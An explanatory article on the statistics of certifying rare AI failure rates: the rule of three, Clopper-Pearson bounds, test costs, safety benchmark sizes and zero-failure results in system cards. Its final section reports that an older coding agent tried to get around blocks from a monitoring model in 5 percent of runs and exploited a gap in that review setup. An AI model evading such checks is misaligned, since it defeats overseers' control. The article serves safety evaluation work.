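# How many test episodes it takes to certify a rare failure rate at deployment scale

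## What is being certified, and how rare must failures be at deployment scale?

Certifying a failure rate means showing, from test results, that a system fails no more often than a stated limit. Testers usually send an AI system, such as a chatbot, a set of queries and count the bad answers. This is called black-box testing because the tester looks only at the system's inputs and outputs. It works well for common failures. If a chatbot gets one arithmetic question in twenty wrong, a few hundred questions are enough to give a fair idea of the rate.

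Rare failures are harder to test for, because people send a popular system far more queries after its release than testers sent before it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that the usual test set has hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day. A model can pass every test in such a set and still fail on its first day in public use, even if the testers made no mistakes.

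Some researchers want to get around this by looking inside the model. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about work at the Alignment Research Center, which studies the theory of AI safety, Hilton (2025) argued that such "white-box" methods hold more promise for catastrophic failures too rare for random sampling to find. These methods are at an early stage, and *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* acknowledged that the center's approach had not yet beaten importance sampling, an older technique in which testers sample from a distribution where failures are more common and then reweight the results. The standard practice is still to send queries and grade the answers.

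### Failure rates and the queries behind them

A trial is one test episode, independent of the others, that counts as a single pass or failure. For a chatbot, it is typically one question and one answer. For an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, it may be a session of several hundred steps, which still counts as one trial. The grader is the person, program or model that decides whether the output was a failure.

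The failure rate, p, is the probability that one query, drawn from a stated distribution and answered once, produces the failure in question. The distribution describes which kinds of query the population contains and how common each kind is. A model's failure rate is defined only for a particular distribution. For example, the same chatbot will give instructions for making chlorine gas much more often when the queries come from people trying to extract those instructions than when they come from schoolchildren doing homework.

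Jones and colleagues point out that a test can miss a failure either because test inputs and deployment inputs come from different distributions or because deployment is so much larger than the test. They set the first problem aside by assuming that the distributions are identical, and the arithmetic below makes the same assumption. In practice, the deployment distribution keeps changing. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported that messages involving images and other media had grown to 7.8 percent of the total since the release of a new image model in April 2026, and that in France and Czechia the share of messages from users aged 35 or older had risen by more than ten percentage points in a year.

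The model's answer is also subject to chance. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. The query-level failure probability is the chance that any one answer to a fixed query is a failure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 openly harmful requests to five models with safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer to each, choosing the likeliest word at every step, 1.6 percent of the requests produced something harmful. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 percent produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent. The higher figures depend heavily on the accuracy of the grader model that scored the answers, because even one false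 alarm in 10,000 would flag most requests at least once. The requests were also chosen to be harmful, so none of these percentages is a failure rate for ordinary use.

The failure rate is the average of the query-level probabilities over the distribution, so very different models can have the same rate. A rate of one in a million could mean that every query has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, that one query in a million fails every time, or that one query in a thousand fails once in a thousand answers. These cases need different fixes, but if users send queries independently and the model answers each once, the expected number of failures is the same in all three.

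### From a rate to a number of failures

Suppose a bent coin has a one in ten chance of landing heads, and heads stands for a failure. The expected number of heads in ten tosses, meaning the average over many sets of ten, is 10 × 0.1 = 1. In any one set, the chance of no heads is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. The chance of at least one head is therefore about 65 percent, with a 39 percent chance of exactly one and a 26 percent chance of two or more.

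This is the binomial model. It assumes a fixed number of independent tries, each with the same probability of failure. For deployment, the number of tries is the exposure, N: the number of queries the system will answer over a stated period. The probability of exactly k failures is

C(N, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the N queries fail. Two results follow from it:

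Expected number of failures = Np

Chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The second comes from the coin argument. Each query passes with probability 1 − p, so all N pass with probability (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so (1 − p)^N is very close to exp(−Np), and the chance of at least one failure is about 1 − exp(−Np). For the coin, this approximation gives 63 percent, and the exact answer is 65 percent. The error is negligible at the failure rates that matter for a large AI service.

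The average number of harmful outputs is easy to confuse with the chance of at least one. Angell and colleagues give the example of a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, and correctly say that it would produce one such output a day on average. Their footnote also approximates the chance of at least one as Np, the number of queries times the chance per query, which would make it a certainty. That approximation holds only when Np is well below 1. Here Np is 1 and the chance is 63 percent, so more than a third of days would pass without a harmful output.

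The model allows some queries to be more dangerous than others. For a fixed list of queries with failure probabilities q1, …, qN, Jones and colleagues compute the chance of at least one failure as 1 − (1 − q1)(1 − q2)…(1 − qN). If the queries are drawn independently from the distribution, averaging over the draws gives 1 − (1 − p)^N again.

The assumption that episodes are independent matters more. Suppose a phrase that triggers the failure spreads on social media and thousands of people try it on the same afternoon. The expected number of failures is still Np if p already accounts for such episodes, because expected values add even when events are linked. But the failures come in bursts, so more days have none and some have many more than usual. The formula for the probability of at least one failure therefore overstates the share of days with any failures.

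### What 500 million queries a day require

Consider a service that answers 500 million queries a day, or 182.5 billion a year.

| Failure rate per query | Expected failures per day | Chance of at least one in a day | Expected failures per year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 (one in a million) | 500 | over 99.9% | 182,500 | over 99.9% |
| 10^-8 (one in 100 million) | 5 | 99.3% | 1,825 | over 99.9% |
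| 10^-9 (one in a billion) | 0.5 | 39% | about 183 | over 99.9% |
| 10^-12 (one in a trillion) | 0.0005 | 0.05% | 0.18 | 17% |
| 5.5 × 10^-14 (one in 18 trillion) | 0.00003 | 0.003% | 0.01 | 1% |

A failure rate of one in a million would look excellent in any ordinary test, but here it produces 500 failures a day. At one in a billion, the service has a better than even chance of getting through a given day without a failure, but it would still average 15 failures a month.

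Solving the same formulas for the failure rate gives the target rate, the largest failure rate acceptable for deployment. If the developer can accept m failures over the period, the target is m/N. If it wants the chance of any failure to stay below d, the target is −ln(1 − d)/N, which is close to d/N for small d. Keeping the chance of any failure in a year below 1 percent therefore requires a rate of about 0.01005 / 182.5 billion, or 5.5 × 10^-14.

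Sometimes only a small part of the traffic can produce the failure. If one query in 10,000 asks about dangerous chemicals, and no other query can lead to the failure, then only 50,000 queries a day matter, and the target failure rate for those queries is 10,000 times higher, at 5.5 × 10^-10. That target is still very small, and it is valid only if the developer knows the share of such queries and the rest cannot produce the failure.

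Real services are larger than this example. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* summarizes a study by researchers at OpenAI, Harvard and Duke, which found that people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025. The study left out business and education accounts, users under 18 and people who had not logged in, so the full volume was higher. If each message counts as a query, a failure rate of one in a billion means an average of 2.5 failures a day and a 92 percent chance of at least one on any given day. The target failure rate for a 1 percent chance of any failure in a year drops to 1.1 × 10^-14.

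OpenAI's more recent figures are for people, not messages. Friar (2026), in *The Work Now Within Reach*, reported more than one billion weekly users across the company's products in September 2026, up from the 700 million who used ChatGPT weekly in mid-2025. If each user sends as many messages as in mid-2025, the total is about 3.6 billion a day. That is probably an underestimate, since Friar also found that people on individual plans send roughly 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month. For Google, Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reported traffic through the company's programming interface of nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, or about 46 trillion a day, a token being a word or a piece of one. At 10,000 tokens per query, a figure chosen only for illustration, that would be 4.6 billion queries a day.

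A target failure rate based on exposure has to fall in proportion as exposure grows. PPC Land's *ChatGPT usage reaches 700 million users as personal applications dominate platform growth* reports that weekly message volume rose by more than 500 percent between July 2024 and July 2025. A target set at the start of that period would have been at least six times too high by the end.

### Severity sets the target

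How many failures are acceptable depends on what the failure does. A company might accept one wrong answer in a hundred to everyday factual questions, which at 500 million such questions a day is five million wrong answers. It might accept one leak of a user's private data a day, for a target of 2 × 10^-9. For an output that helps someone kill a large number of people, it might insist on the 1 percent chance per year, which makes the target nearly 200 billion times stricter than the one for wrong answers. A single "failure rate" that combines these is of little use, because common, mild failures account for nearly all of it.

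The same problem arises in road safety, where the data are better. *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's 2016 report for the research organization RAND on testing self-driving cars, uses benchmarks from human drivers in the United States, who have 190 reported crashes, 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. It concludes that a few million miles of test driving could demonstrate acceptable safety for crashes and injuries, but that test driving alone is hopeless for deaths.

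People are reluctant to name any acceptable rate for the most severe failures. The Alignment Research Center defines a behavior as catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world, such as an AI engineering assistant proposing a doomsday device. Taken literally, that sets a target rate of zero, which no finite number of passed tests can establish. The Center instead asks how probable the behavior is on a given distribution of inputs, and warns that billions of samples might not contain a single case. Engineers in other fields do set target rates, such as civil aviation's one in a billion per flight hour for catastrophic failures, though a rate per hour is not directly comparable to a rate per query. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), published by MIRI, an institute that has long warned of extinction from AI, adds that mature industries do not begin an operation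 if they cannot guarantee its safety at the required level of confidence. On that view, the developer must set the target and show that the system meets it before release.

### Bounding a rate, estimating it, and comparing two

Testers can have three different goals when studying a rare failure, and each requires a very different amount of testing. Kalra and Paddock worked through all three for road deaths.

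Testers have to observe many failures to estimate a failure rate. For example, estimating the death rate of a self-driving fleet to within 20 percent, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 96 deaths. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles before that many deaths occurred, and a safer fleet would have to drive even farther.

The amount of testing needed to show that one failure rate is lower than another depends on the size of the gap. For a fleet whose true death rate is 20 percent below that of human drivers, Kalra and Paddock's test would need about 5 billion miles. That calculation treats the human rate as known exactly. Comparing two AI models takes more testing because both rates are unknown, and small samples can even rank the models in the wrong order. In the experiment by Angell and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model at first gave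 harmful answers to fewer of the requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but after 1,000 answers per request it had done so for more of them.

Certifying a bound takes less testing than estimating the rate, because the tester only has to show that the rate is below the target. The usual tool is an upper confidence bound, a number computed from test results by a procedure whose output falls below the true rate at most a stated share of the time, such as 5 percent. The system passes if the bound is below the target, even if the true rate is far lower. Kalra and Paddock calculate that showing a death rate no worse than that of human drivers would take 275 million miles without a death, about a thirtieth of the distance needed to estimate the rate.

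That is the least demanding of the three, but it still far exceeds what any developer had driven at the time. Google's cars had covered about 1.3 million miles on their own by the end of 2015, with 11 crashes and no deaths. At the human rate, the expected number of deaths over that distance is 0.014. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had a 98.6 percent chance of causing no deaths over that distance, and a fleet ten times as deadly would have had an 87 percent chance.

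## What does a test with no failures prove?

Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles on their own without a death, but a fleet ten times as deadly as human drivers would probably have done the same. Such a clean record, meaning a test of n trials with no failures, is evidence only against failure rates high enough that a failure would probably have occurred. Testers work out which rates those are to get an upper confidence bound.

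### Deriving the bound

Suppose a system has failure rate p on some distribution of queries. A tester draws n queries independently from that distribution, and the grader makes no mistakes. As with the coin tosses, the probability that all n pass is (1 − p)^n. For 1,000 queries, that probability is 90 percent if the failure rate is one in 10,000, 37 percent if it is one in 1,000, 5 percent if it is three in 1,000 and 0.7 percent if it is five in 1,000. A tester who sees 1,000 passes therefore has good reason to doubt a rate of five in 1,000, but almost no reason to doubt a rate of one in 10,000.

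Where to draw the line depends on how often the tester is willing to be wrong. Call that share α, so that 95 percent confidence means α = 0.05. The bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have a probability of exactly α:

(1 − p)^n = α

1 − p = α^(1/n)

p = 1 − α^(1/n)

If a system's true failure rate is above this bound, the probability of a clean record is below α. With α set at 5 percent, a tester who approves systems only after a clean record will therefore approve such a system less than 5 percent of the time.

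A simpler version comes from taking logarithms of the first line, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln α. Approximating ln(1 − p) as −p, as before, gives p ≈ ln(1/α)/n. With α = 0.05, ln(1/α) is 2.996, or about 3. This is the rule of three: after n trials without failure, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles comes from solving for n instead, dividing 3 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

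| Confidence | Constant | Exact bound, n = 30 | Constant/n, n = 30 | Exact bound, n = 1,000 | Constant/n, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.00 | 0.0950 | 0.1000 | 0.00299 | 0.00300 |
| 95%, two-sided | 3.69 | 0.1157 | 0.1230 | 0.00368 | 0.00369 |
| 99% | 4.61 | 0.1423 | 0.1537 | 0.00459 | 0.00461 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 0.2057 | 0.2303 | 0.00688 | 0.00691 |

The rule of three is about 5 percent above the exact bound at 30 trials and 0.3 percent above it at 1,000. It is always slightly too high, so the error is on the cautious side.

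After a test with no failures, raising the confidence from 95 to 99.9 percent takes 2.3 times as many trials, while lowering the bound on the failure rate tenfold takes ten times as many. Even the tenfold increase is smaller than statistics usually requires. Cook notes in *First time seeing a rare event* that the width of the interval after a clean record shrinks in proportion to 1/n, whereas the width of one based on a moderate mix of passes and failures shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

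Some textbooks and software give 3.69/n where the rule of three gives 3/n. Teaching notes from the University of York, for example, set the probability of a clean record to 2.5 percent instead of 5, because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5 percent chance of error at each end. After a clean record the lower end is zero, which cannot be too high, so the whole 5 percent may seem available for the upper end.

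The MIT course notes *Confidence Intervals for the binomial parameter p* (2015) show that if the tester makes that switch only after seeing no failures, the interval can contain the true rate less often than its stated confidence level. In a test of 20 trials at 99 percent confidence, the switch lowers the upper end from 0.233 to 0.206. If the true rate is just above 0.206, the interval misses it in the 1 percent of tests with no failures and the 0.3 percent with unusually many, so it contains the true rate only 98.7 percent of the time. Certification needs no lower end, so a tester who decides in advance to report only an upper bound can use 3.00.

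### From biology to surgery to chatbots

The exact bound goes back to Clopper and Pearson's *The use of confidence or fiducial limits* (Biometrika, 1934). The usual practice then was to report an estimate plus or minus its standard error. Clopper and Pearson instead looked for limits that would contain the true value in a specified percentage of repeated samples, and published charts for finding these limits or choosing a sample size.

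Their upper limit is the failure rate at which the observed number of failures, or fewer, would have a small, fixed probability α. This definition works for any number of failures. With zero failures, α is the probability of a clean record, so the definition reduces to (1 − p)^n = α, with α/2 in place of α for a two-sided interval.

The shortcut came much later, from medicine. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, trace it to a 1981 note by Louis and a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in the Journal of the American Medical Association, titled "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" The 1983 article imagines a dye for X-ray images that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A report on a new dye then describes 167 patients, none of whom had a reaction. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the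 new dye's risk is 3/167, or 1.8 percent, which is 12 times the risk of the old one. If the two dyes were equally risky, 78 percent of reports on 167 patients would show no reactions.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) made the same point to surgeons a decade later in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. They collected published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder, none of which reported an injury to a major blood vessel that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds on the rate of such injuries still ranged from 4 to 120 per 1,000 operations, depending on the size of the series. One of the published reports called keyhole surgery the method of choice for removing an appendix. Eypasch and colleagues considered such statements premature or even irresponsible when based on a single study.

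Researchers now use the same mathematics for language models. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the 1983 bound to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs. Kaur calculates that 299 prompts without a harmful output are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1 percent at 95 percent confidence. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) computes Clopper-Pearson intervals for harmful outputs, but criticizes them for giving a trivial lower bound of zero when no harmful output appears. This is a drawback for someone trying to prove that a model is dangerous, but it doesn't affect certification, which depends on the upper bound.

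### Why the usual error bar disappears

Most reports of test results use a different formula. If the observed failure rate is r, the standard 95 percent interval is

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n).

When a test has no failures, the observed failure rate r is zero, so the interval runs from zero to zero, whether the test had ten trials or ten million. The formula uses r to estimate how much results would vary from one test to the next, and when every trial has the same result, that estimate is zero.

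In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found this on a benchmark of 20 questions about using software tools, where some models' error bars shrank to zero. They warn against the formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions and consider it adequate for thousands. But thousands of trials are still too few for rare failures, because the formula's accuracy depends on the expected number of failures. If a system fails once in 100 million queries, a test of a million trials will show no failures 99 percent of the time, and in each of those cases the formula will give an interval that excludes the true rate.

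The formula can be inaccurate even when a few failures are likely. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated that with 592 trials and a true rate of 0.005, the formula's 95 percent interval contains the true rate only 79.2 percent of the time. About 5 percent of such tests have no failures and give an interval of zero width. Another 15 percent have exactly one failure and give an interval that ends at 0.004997, just below the true rate.

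Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements, a Bayesian interval, which requires an assumption about which rates were plausible beforehand, and the Wilson interval, an approximation from 1927. They prefer these to the Clopper-Pearson interval because Clopper-Pearson is usually wider than necessary. This makes sense for comparing models on a benchmark, but certification needs a firm limit on how often a bad system passes. After n episodes with no failures, the one-sided 95 percent Wilson upper bound is about 2.7/n. A system with a failure rate just above that would still show no failures 6.7 percent of the time, so the tester would be wrong more often than the stated 5 percent. The exact Clopper-Pearson bound avoids this and is just as easy to compute.

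### What 95 percent confidence means

The 95 percent describes how the procedure performs over many tests. If testers used it repeatedly, on any mixture of systems, the bound would fall below the true failure rate at most 5 percent of the time. Bowyer and colleagues note that finding the probability that a particular system's failure rate is below the bound requires a Bayesian calculation, and that people commonly mistake the 95 percent for that probability.

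Suppose a developer tests 1,000 systems with 3,000 trials each. Some of the systems never fail, and the others fail once in 1,000 trials on average, which the developer considers unacceptable. Each unacceptable system has a 5 percent chance of getting through its test without a failure.

If 500 of 1,000 systems are unacceptable, about 25 of them will pass along with the 500 acceptable ones, so 95 percent of the systems that pass are acceptable. If 990 are unacceptable, about 49 of them will pass along with the 10 acceptable ones, so only 17 percent of the systems that pass are acceptable. If all 1,000 are unacceptable, about 50 will pass, and none of those is acceptable. The test stops 95 percent of the unacceptable systems in all three cases. The share of passing systems that are acceptable also depends on how many were acceptable to begin with, which can't be learned from a clean record.

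The bound is also not an estimate of the failure rate. After 3,000 trials without a failure, a developer whose service gets 500 million queries a day has not ruled out 500,000 failures a day, but has no reason to expect that many. Eypasch and colleagues make the same point about surgery: a small series of operations has a higher upper bound than a large one, but that doesn't mean the operation is more dangerous for the patients in the small series.

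Treating the bound as a cautious estimate can be reckless. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn, the daughter of one of them, who was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening program after about 13,000 correct negative results. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 13,000 on the test's false-positive rate. If that bound is used as the actual rate, the chance that the baby had the disease is about 2 percent, compared with 100 percent if the rate is zero. Using the bound made the disease seem unlikely because a higher false-positive rate makes a positive result more likely to be wrong.

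A clean record is especially weak evidence for choosing between two low harm rates. Kaur measures this with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a result is under two hypotheses. In a test of 520 prompts, a clean record is 0.77 times as probable at a harm rate of one in 1,000 as at one in 2,000. If the two rates seemed equally likely before the test, a clean record lowers the probability of the higher one from 50 percent to about 44 percent. A clean record of that size therefore gives very little support to a developer's claim that a new model is twice as safe as the last one.

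### Why fewer trials cannot be enough

The derivation shows that about 3/p trials without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate of p at 95 percent confidence. Any black-box test that always passes a system that never fails needs at least that many trials.

The proof compares a perfect system, which never fails, with a copy that works the same way except that each answer has an independent probability p of being replaced with a failure. The chance that no answer is replaced in n trials is (1 − p)^n. When none is replaced, the copy's answers have the same distribution as the perfect system's. The test always passes the perfect system, so it must then pass the copy too. The copy therefore passes with probability at least (1 − p)^n.

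A tester who wants the copy to pass no more than a share α of the time needs (1 − p)^n ≤ α, which means

n ≥ ln(1/α) / (−ln(1 − p)),

or about ln(1/α)/p. This is the number that the clean-record test needs, so that number is both sufficient and necessary.

The proof holds however skilled the tester is. The tester can read every answer in full, choose each query based on the earlier answers and use any statistical method. None of this helps until the copy fails, because before then there is no difference to find.

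In the flawed copy every query is equally dangerous, while real failures often depend on what the user asks. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, shows that searching for the dangerous queries does not help in the worst case. He compares a safe model with one that behaves identically except on a hidden set of trigger queries. The set is random, so that each new query has the same small chance ε of being a trigger, whatever the tester has learned so far. Srivastava concludes that m queries include a trigger with probability at most mε. His construction also supports the sharper result that m different queries all miss with probability (1 − ε)^m, the same expression as before.

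Srivastava also says that a tester sampling at random, with a trigger rate of one in 1,000, requires 2,996 queries for a 95 percent chance of hitting a trigger and 4,606 for a 99 percent chance. His proof shows only that these numbers are enough. The inequality above gives exact minimums of 2,995 and 4,603.

A test needs fewer trials if a perfect system doesn't always have to pass, but this reduction isn't useful. A tester could flip a coin after every clean record and reject the system on tails. The flawed copy would then pass half as often, so about 2.3/p trials would be enough instead of 3/p, but half of all perfect systems would fail the test.

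No method can give a valid 95 percent upper bound lower than 1 − 0.05^(1/n) after n trials without a failure. Suppose one did, and take a system whose true failure rate lies between that method's bound and 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The system would have a clean record more than 5 percent of the time, and each time the bound would be below the true rate, so the method would be wrong more often than a 95 percent bound allows. *On construction of the smallest one-sided confidence interval* (2010) credits Bol'shev in 1965 and Wang in 2006 with independently proving which one-sided interval is the smallest. According to *Exact confidence intervals and hypothesis tests for parameters of discrete distributions* (2014), Bol'shev's result also covers tests with failures, as long as the bound never goes down when the number of failures goes up.

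Kaur reaches the same conclusion from information theory. The data processing inequality, a standard theorem, implies that relabeling, combining or reformatting results cannot add evidence beyond what the raw results contain. A stricter grader can change the result, but only because it changes what counts as a failure, and therefore the rate being tested.

To certify a low rate with fewer trials, a tester needs a reason from outside the test record to rule out the flawed copy. The tester might know which queries are dangerous, or be justified in believing that serious failures do not occur without many near misses.

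## How many failure-free episodes does a deployment-scale claim need, and how many are run today?

Without such a reason, the tester has to run the full number of trials. The table gives the fewest trials that can certify each target rate if none of them fails.

| Target rate | Trials at 95% confidence | Trials at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-2 | 299 | 459 |
| 10^-3 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 10^-4 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
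| 10^-5 | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 10^-6 | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |
| 10^-7 | about 30 million | about 46 million |
| 10^-8 | about 300 million | about 461 million |
| 10^-9 | about 3 billion | about 4.6 billion |

A system that only just meets the target will usually fail such a test, because the test allows no failures. At 95 percent confidence, a system with half the target failure rate has a 22 percent chance of passing, and one with a tenth of the target rate has a 74 percent chance. To have a 95 percent chance of passing, a system must fail about 58 times less often than the target allows. For a target of one failure in a million queries, that is about one failure in 58 million.

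### From a number of failures to a number of trials

A developer is more likely to begin with a number of failures than with a rate. Suppose it can accept an expected m failures over an exposure of N queries. The target rate is then m/N, and by the rule of three the test needs

n ≈ 3 / (m/N) = 3N/m

trials without a failure. For the service with 500 million queries a day, holding the expected number to one a day takes 3 × 500 million = 1.5 billion trials, or three days of traffic. Holding it to one a month takes 45 billion trials, or 90 days of traffic.

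The test therefore has to be 3/m times as large as the deployment to bound the expected number of failures at m. A failure-free test as large as the whole deployment only bounds it at three. For a given bound on failures per day, the test needs the same number of days' traffic whatever the size of the service. For example, a service with a million queries a day needs 3 million failure-free trials, or three days of its traffic, to bound expected failures at one a day.

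Under the same rule, a developer needs fewer trials to support a narrower claim. If only the 50,000 queries a day about dangerous chemicals can lead to the failure, as in the earlier example, 150,000 clean trials drawn from those queries are enough to support a claim of at most one failure a day.

Limiting the chance of any failure at all takes much more testing. If that chance must stay below d, the target rate is −ln(1 − d)/N, and the number of trials at 95 percent confidence is

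n ≈ 3.00 × N / (−ln(1 − d)).

For d = 1 percent, this comes to about 298 times the exposure. The problem is the same as in the first row of the table. If each day of traffic is one trial, and any failure that day fails the trial, then showing that fewer than 1 percent of days have a failure takes 299 clean days. Covering a single day of the example service takes about 149 billion failure-free queries, and covering a year takes about 54 trillion, or nearly three centuries of traffic. Accepting a 10 percent chance of a failure reduces the multiple from 298 to 28.

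### What the trials would cost

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for the company's most capable public model. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists the same prices for OpenAI's top model, with a 50 percent discount for batch jobs, which customers submit in bulk and collect later. At these prices, a short chat exchange with 500 tokens in the question and 500 in the answer costs 2.4 cents (0.4 for the question and 2 for the answer), or 1.2 cents with the batch discount.

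Long agent tasks cost far more. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* reports results on the Intelligence Index, a set of benchmarks. With Fable 5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, the average task cost $26.54 and took 44.1 minutes. The table uses $26.54 as the price of a long agent episode.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Trials | Short chat answers | Long agent episodes |
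|---|---|---|---|
| Rate below 10^-3 | 2,995 | $72 | $79,000 |
| Rate below 10^-5 | 299,572 | $7,200 | $8 million |
| Rate below 10^-6 | 3 million | $72,000 | $80 million |
| Rate below 10^-7 | 30 million | $720,000 | $795 million |
| Rate below 10^-9 | 3 billion | $72 million | $80 billion |
| At most one expected failure a day at 500 million queries a day | 1.5 billion | $36 million | $40 billion |
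| At most a 1% chance of any failure in a year at that volume | 54 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $1,400 trillion |

Cost is a major obstacle to testing short answers only when the target failure rate is very low. A large AI company could generate 30 million answers for less than a million dollars, enough to certify a rate of one in 10 million. For long agent episodes, the same budget would cover enough tests to certify a rate of about one in 10,000.

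These prices are only a rough guide. A developer that tests its own model pays for computing rather than the list price, so its costs are probably lower. Much everyday traffic probably goes to cheaper models, since OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the model for everyday work. But many models reason at length before they answer. An extra 5,000 tokens of reasoning at $40 per million would add 20 cents to each answer and raise the cost of 1.5 billion answers from $36 million to $336 million.

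A model or a person also has to grade each answer. If a model at the same price reads each 1,000-token exchange and writes a 50-token verdict, grading adds one cent per trial, or $15 million for 1.5 billion trials. If people spend one minute grading each answer, the work takes 25 million hours, which is a year of full-time work for about 12,500 people.

Time may be a tighter limit than money. A company that can serve 500 million queries a day could run 1.5 billion test queries in three days if it served no customers, or in 300 days if it used 1 percent of its capacity. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later, and Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 after 69 days. At that pace, several newer models would be released before a 300-day test finished. Showing that the expected number of failures over a model's 75-day life is at most one would take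 225 days of testing, even at full capacity.

Agent episodes are slower still. Bounding the failure rate at one in a million takes three million episodes, which at 44.1 minutes each would take 251 years to run one after another. With 10,000 running at once, they would take nine days. A bound of one in a billion would take 25 years with the same number running at once.

### The size of public test suites

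The tests that developers cite most often are far smaller than any of this. In July 2026, Kaur examined eight widely used safety test suites, each with between 250 and 2,100 prompts. For a range of assumed harm rates, Kaur calculated the probability that a model would complete a suite with no harmful outputs, which Kaur called the false-certification probability. The table applies the same calculation to five of the suites.

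| Suite | Prompts | 95% upper bound after a clean record | Chance of a clean record at a rate of 10^-2 | At 10^-3 | At 10^-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1.19% | 8.1% | 77.9% | 97.5% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.95% | 4.3% | 73.1% | 96.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.75% | 1.8% | 67.0% | 96.1% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 0.14% | under 0.1% | 12.2% | 81.1% |

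These suites can be useful for common failures. Seven of the eight have at least the 299 prompts needed to rule out a harm rate of 1 percent, and Kaur disputes critics' claim that such benchmarks are nearly worthless. However, a model that fails on one in 1,000 prompts is more likely than not to get through AdvBench without a failure. Even if the largest suite matched ordinary traffic, a model that completed it without a failure could still fail about 700,000 times a day at the example service.

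The calculation treats the suites as more alike than they are. XSTest measures how often a model refuses harmless questions, so a clean record on it is not evidence about harmful answers. SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test, and choosing the safe option from a list is a different task from answering a dangerous request safely. Kaur acknowledges both differences, but puts the suites on one scale because developers cite them all to support the same kind of claim.

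The suites are even weaker for comparing models. If a new model lowers the harm rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, AdvBench has a 22.6 percent chance of detecting the improvement in Kaur's simulations, and the 2,100 SafetyBench questions have a 59.3 percent chance. An 80 percent chance would take about 3,679 prompts for each model.

Kaur treats 100,000 independent trials as the most that a developer can feasibly run, and concludes that failure-free results cannot certify a rate of one in 100,000. Cost is a poor reason for that limit on chat answers, because 100,000 short answers cost $2,400 at the prices above. The same number of long agent episodes would cost $2.7 million, which the largest developers could still afford. The limit probably comes from a shortage of distinct, realistic prompts and reliable graders. A developer can easily sample many answers to each prompt in a small suite,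 but those are less informative than answers to the same number of new prompts.

### Reported zeros in system cards

Developers publish many of their own results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. A result of zero failures in a system card can help certify a failure rate only if the developer also gives the number of trials. In nine public disclosures by AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers of both harmful outputs and trials.

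OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has zeros of both kinds. One test concerned Auto-review, a feature of the coding agent Codex in which a second model can block risky commands. OpenAI started each run just after a block and counted how often the agent tried to get around it. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5 percent of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI does not say how many runs there were.

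The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, exploited a gap in the Auto-review setup in 0.3 percent of its runs. If OpenAI rounded that figure to one decimal place, there were at least 286 runs, because one failure in fewer runs would round to 0.4 percent or more. If Astra had the same number of runs, its zero failures support an upper bound of about 1 percent or lower on its failure rate. The true number of runs may be much higher, and with 30,000 the bound would be 0.01 percent.

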